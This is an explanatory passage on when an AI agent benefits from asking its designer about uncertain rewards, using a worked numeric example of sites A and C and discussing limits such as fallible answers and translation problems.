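Asking the designer is very useful when a mistake would be serious. Suppose site C is worth either 30 or −1,000, site A is worth 10, and asking lowers the agent's reward by 1. Without asking, the agent should enter site C only if the chance that it is good exceeds about 98%. If the designer always answers correctly, asking is better than going straight to site A whenever the chance that site C is good exceeds 5%.

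But her answer may be wrong. The evaluator who missed the vulnerability would have approved the code if the agent had asked her. The agent also has to describe site C in terms she understands, which is itself a translation problem. Arbital adds that an agent whose definition of "programmer" relies on outdated physics might not know whom to ask.

The agent also needs a way to decide when to ask, and translation works badly for this. Both translated values for site C are below the 10 at site A, so the agent would go to site A without asking. It has to allow for rewards outside the range its designer originally listed to recognize that asking is worthwhile.
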